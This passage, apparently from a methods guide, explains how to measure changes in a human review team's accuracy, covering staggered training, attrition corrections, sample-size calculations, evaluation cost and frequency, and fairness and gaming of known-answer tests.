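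Roth and Sant'Anna applied this approach to a course that taught Chicago police officers to treat people fairly, which the officers took in a random order. The original study had reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but a statistical error had inflated them. After the correction, the effect on complaints was not significant and the effect on force was borderline. The first corrected analysis could rule out only reductions in complaints of more than 33%. For the same officers and course, the more efficient method ruled out reductions of more than 13%.

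The staggered design still assumes that people don't respond to the course before they take it. A reviewer who knows that training is coming next month might put off learning a difficult rule until then. This would lower the scores of the groups still waiting and make the course look better than it is. Reviewers who have taken the course may also pass on tips to colleagues who haven't, which would make the course look less effective than it is. Training whole teams together reduces this sharing but leaves fewer groups to randomize.

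### Accounting for the people who left

The six stayers gained two points when they worked without software on cases of constant difficulty. The manager may want to know how much the original ten would have gained if nobody had left, for instance to judge whether a quarter's practice is worth paying for, but the four who left have no second score.

Surveys have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, report that a US panel on family incomes lost nearly half of its original members between 1968 and 1989, and that an election panel lost 36% in under a year. They stress that researchers can't tell from the panel's own data whether the losses have biased the results.

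One common correction gives extra weight to stayers who resemble the leavers. Suppose five of the ten reviewers had low scores on the entry test, and two of those five stayed. Of the five with high entry scores, four stayed. The two low scorers who stayed gained 3 points each, and the four high scorers gained 1.5, for an average of 2. Each stayer's weight is 1 divided by the chance of staying:

| Entry score | Chance of staying | Weight per stayer | Total weight | Gain |
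|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2/5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| High | 4/5 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.5 |

The weighted gain is 2.25 points. This estimate is right only if leavers would have improved as much as stayers with similar entry scores. The method doesn't correct the estimate if people left because they were getting worse in a way that nothing on record predicted. It also uses two people to represent five, so one unusual reviewer can change the answer a lot.

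The alternative is to admit ignorance about the leavers and calculate a range. If they would have changed by x points on average, the original team's change is:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × x

If the leavers' change, x, could be anything from −5 to +5 points, the original team's change lies between −0.8 and +3.2 points. The original team improved unless the leavers would have got more than three points worse, and a manager may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to guess x itself. With no limit on x, the leavers could have gone from 77% to anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the range would run from −29.6 to +10.4 points, which is too wide to be useful. The manager should therefore choose the limits from past records, such as how much reviewers' scores usually change in a quarter.

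The range from −0.8 to +3.2 also assumes that the stayers' two-point gain is exact. Allowing for chance would extend the range by about 2.5 points at each end. The range's width is the share of people who left multiplied by the width of the limits on x, so a team that lost one person in ten would have a range of only one point.

Deng and colleagues recommend new random samples as a better solution for surveys. People who drop out of a survey are still part of the population, so a new sample includes people like them and shows how the whole population has changed. In simulations with 10,000 panel members and 5,000 new recruits, they made dropout depend on answers that the survey never collected. A model that assumed no such dependence gave 95% intervals that never contained the true value of one main parameter, while intervals from a model that used the recruits more flexibly contained it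 98% of the time. Even that model needs an assumption about how earlier and later answers jointly affect dropout.

For an oversight team, this works only for reviewers who stop taking the tests but keep working. The manager can't include people who have left the vendor in a new sample. The sample would contain joiners instead, and their results don't show how the leavers would have done.

### The complete account

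Putting together the comparisons from the previous sections gives the full explanation for the ten-person team:

| Cause | Comparison | Points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Stayers on equally hard cases in both quarters, without software | +2 | 2.2 |
| Harder cases | Stayers on anchor cases and the second quarter's cases, without software | −4 | 2.2 |
| Software | Stayers with and without software in the second quarter | +3 | 2.2 |
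| Joiners | Joiners and stayers in the second quarter | +1 | 0.9 |
| Leavers | Stayers and leavers in the first quarter | +2 | 1.05 |
| Whole team | All ten reviewers in each quarter | +4 | 1.7 |

The total change in the team's score is clearly different from zero at the usual 95% level, but none of the estimated effects of the five causes is. The manager can be fairly sure that the score went up, but much less sure which causes raised it.

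The order of the steps also matters if the software adds three points on the harder cases but only two on cases like the first quarter's, as in the earlier example. Neither order is more correct, so the manager could test reviewers with and without the software on both sets of cases and report the average of the two orders, +2.5 points for the software and −3.5 for the cases. Reporting that the software helps more on hard cases would be even more useful, since that is a reason to switch it on for them.

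### How many cases and reviewers are enough

Each stayer judged 100 known-answer cases a quarter, for a total of 600. With only 300, the standard error of their original one-point gain would be about 3.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +7, which is compatible with a large improvement or a large decline.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For a gain of d, starting from an accuracy of about p:

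cases per quarter = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.82 and d = 0.02, the study needs about 5,800 independent cases per quarter, or nearly 1,000 for each stayer. With the 600 cases they actually judged, the chance of detecting a two-point gain was only about 15%. Detecting a four-point gain would require one-fourth as many cases, about 1,450.

Using the same cases in both quarters reduces the number, because their difficulty cancels out:

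cases needed = 5,800 × (1 − correlation between the two judgements of a case)

Suppose, as before, that the share of reviewers who get a case right varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points. Judgements of the same case by two different people then have a correlation of about 0.27, and the team needs about 4,200 judgements a quarter. Each half of the team can judge one batch of 700 cases in the first quarter and the other half's batch in the second, so nobody sees a case twice. If the same person judges each case both times, the correlation may be higher. At 0.5, the team would need 2,900 judgements, but reviewers might remember their answers.

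More cases can't make up for having too few people. Suppose reviewers' true gains vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the manager wants to estimate the average gain among reviewers like these, the standard error with six stayers is at least 3/√6 = 1.2 points, however many cases they judge. Detecting a two-point gain with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.7, so the study would need at least 18 stayers even with unlimited cases. With 36 stayers, each would need to judge about 315 cases.

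This limit doesn't apply if the manager only wants to know whether these six people improved. Even then, the manager should spread each person's cases over the quarter, because a bad week affects many of their judgements at once.

A vendor with several similar teams can pool their data. Ten such teams would have 60 stayers, and with 100 cases per stayer, the study would have about a 70% chance of detecting a two-point gain.

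### Cost, gaming and fairness

If a case takes three minutes, 5,800 cases take 290 hours, or about 9% of the working time of six full-time reviewers. Settling the correct answers takes longer, because three experts who each spend three minutes on every case would need 870 hours a quarter. The design with two batches of 700 cases needs only 210 expert hours for both quarters. This saving in expert time is a better reason to reuse cases than the saving in reviewers' time.

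Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to evaluate an AI agent, and the same reasoning works for a team. When random error is small:

best interval between rounds = √(2 × cost of a round / (cost of being wrong × rate of drift))

If a round costs four times as much, the manager should wait twice as long between rounds. For the interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied, the uncertainty took roughly five weeks to grow as large as the biggest change they saw around a software release. Reviewers may drift at a different rate, which a vendor would have to estimate from its own records. Their model also implies that measurement has no value if nobody would act on it, so a manager who will buy the same training course whatever the results show has no reason to pay for measurement.

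When a test affects people's pay, they may find ways to do well on it without getting better at the job. Reviewers may share answers or take extra care over cases that look planted. A vendor that wants to keep a contract may give the planted cases to its best people, or drop weak reviewers the week before a test. The developer can make this harder by choosing the cases and the reviewers itself and keeping the answers from the vendor. It should also have experts recheck a random sample of ordinary work. If accuracy rises by four points on planted cases but by only one point on similar ordinary ones, the reviewers have probably learned about the test.

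A study precise enough to judge a group can still be unfair to individuals. Suppose a vendor suspends any reviewer who gets fewer than 75 of 100 known-answer cases right in a quarter. A reviewer whose true accuracy is 80% has about a 9% chance of falling below that line in any one quarter, and about a 31% chance of doing so at least once in a year. The vendor would regularly suspend reviewers who are accurate enough, and the study would lose stayers to bad luck.

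It is better not to use the study's scores to decide who keeps their job, at least not without a second test on different cases. If pay depends on accuracy, staggered training will unfairly lower the earnings of the people who take the course last. The vendor could hold bonuses constant until everyone has taken it. Nobody should be paid less because the software was off for their cases.

Reviewers should know that some of their cases are tests, even if they don't know which. After each round, they should be able to challenge an answer they think is wrong. Some benchmark datasets have error rates of up to 10%, so reviewers will sometimes be right, and each successful challenge corrects the scores of everyone else who judged that case. The manager can limit challenges to cases the team won't see again, to avoid revealing answers needed for the next round.
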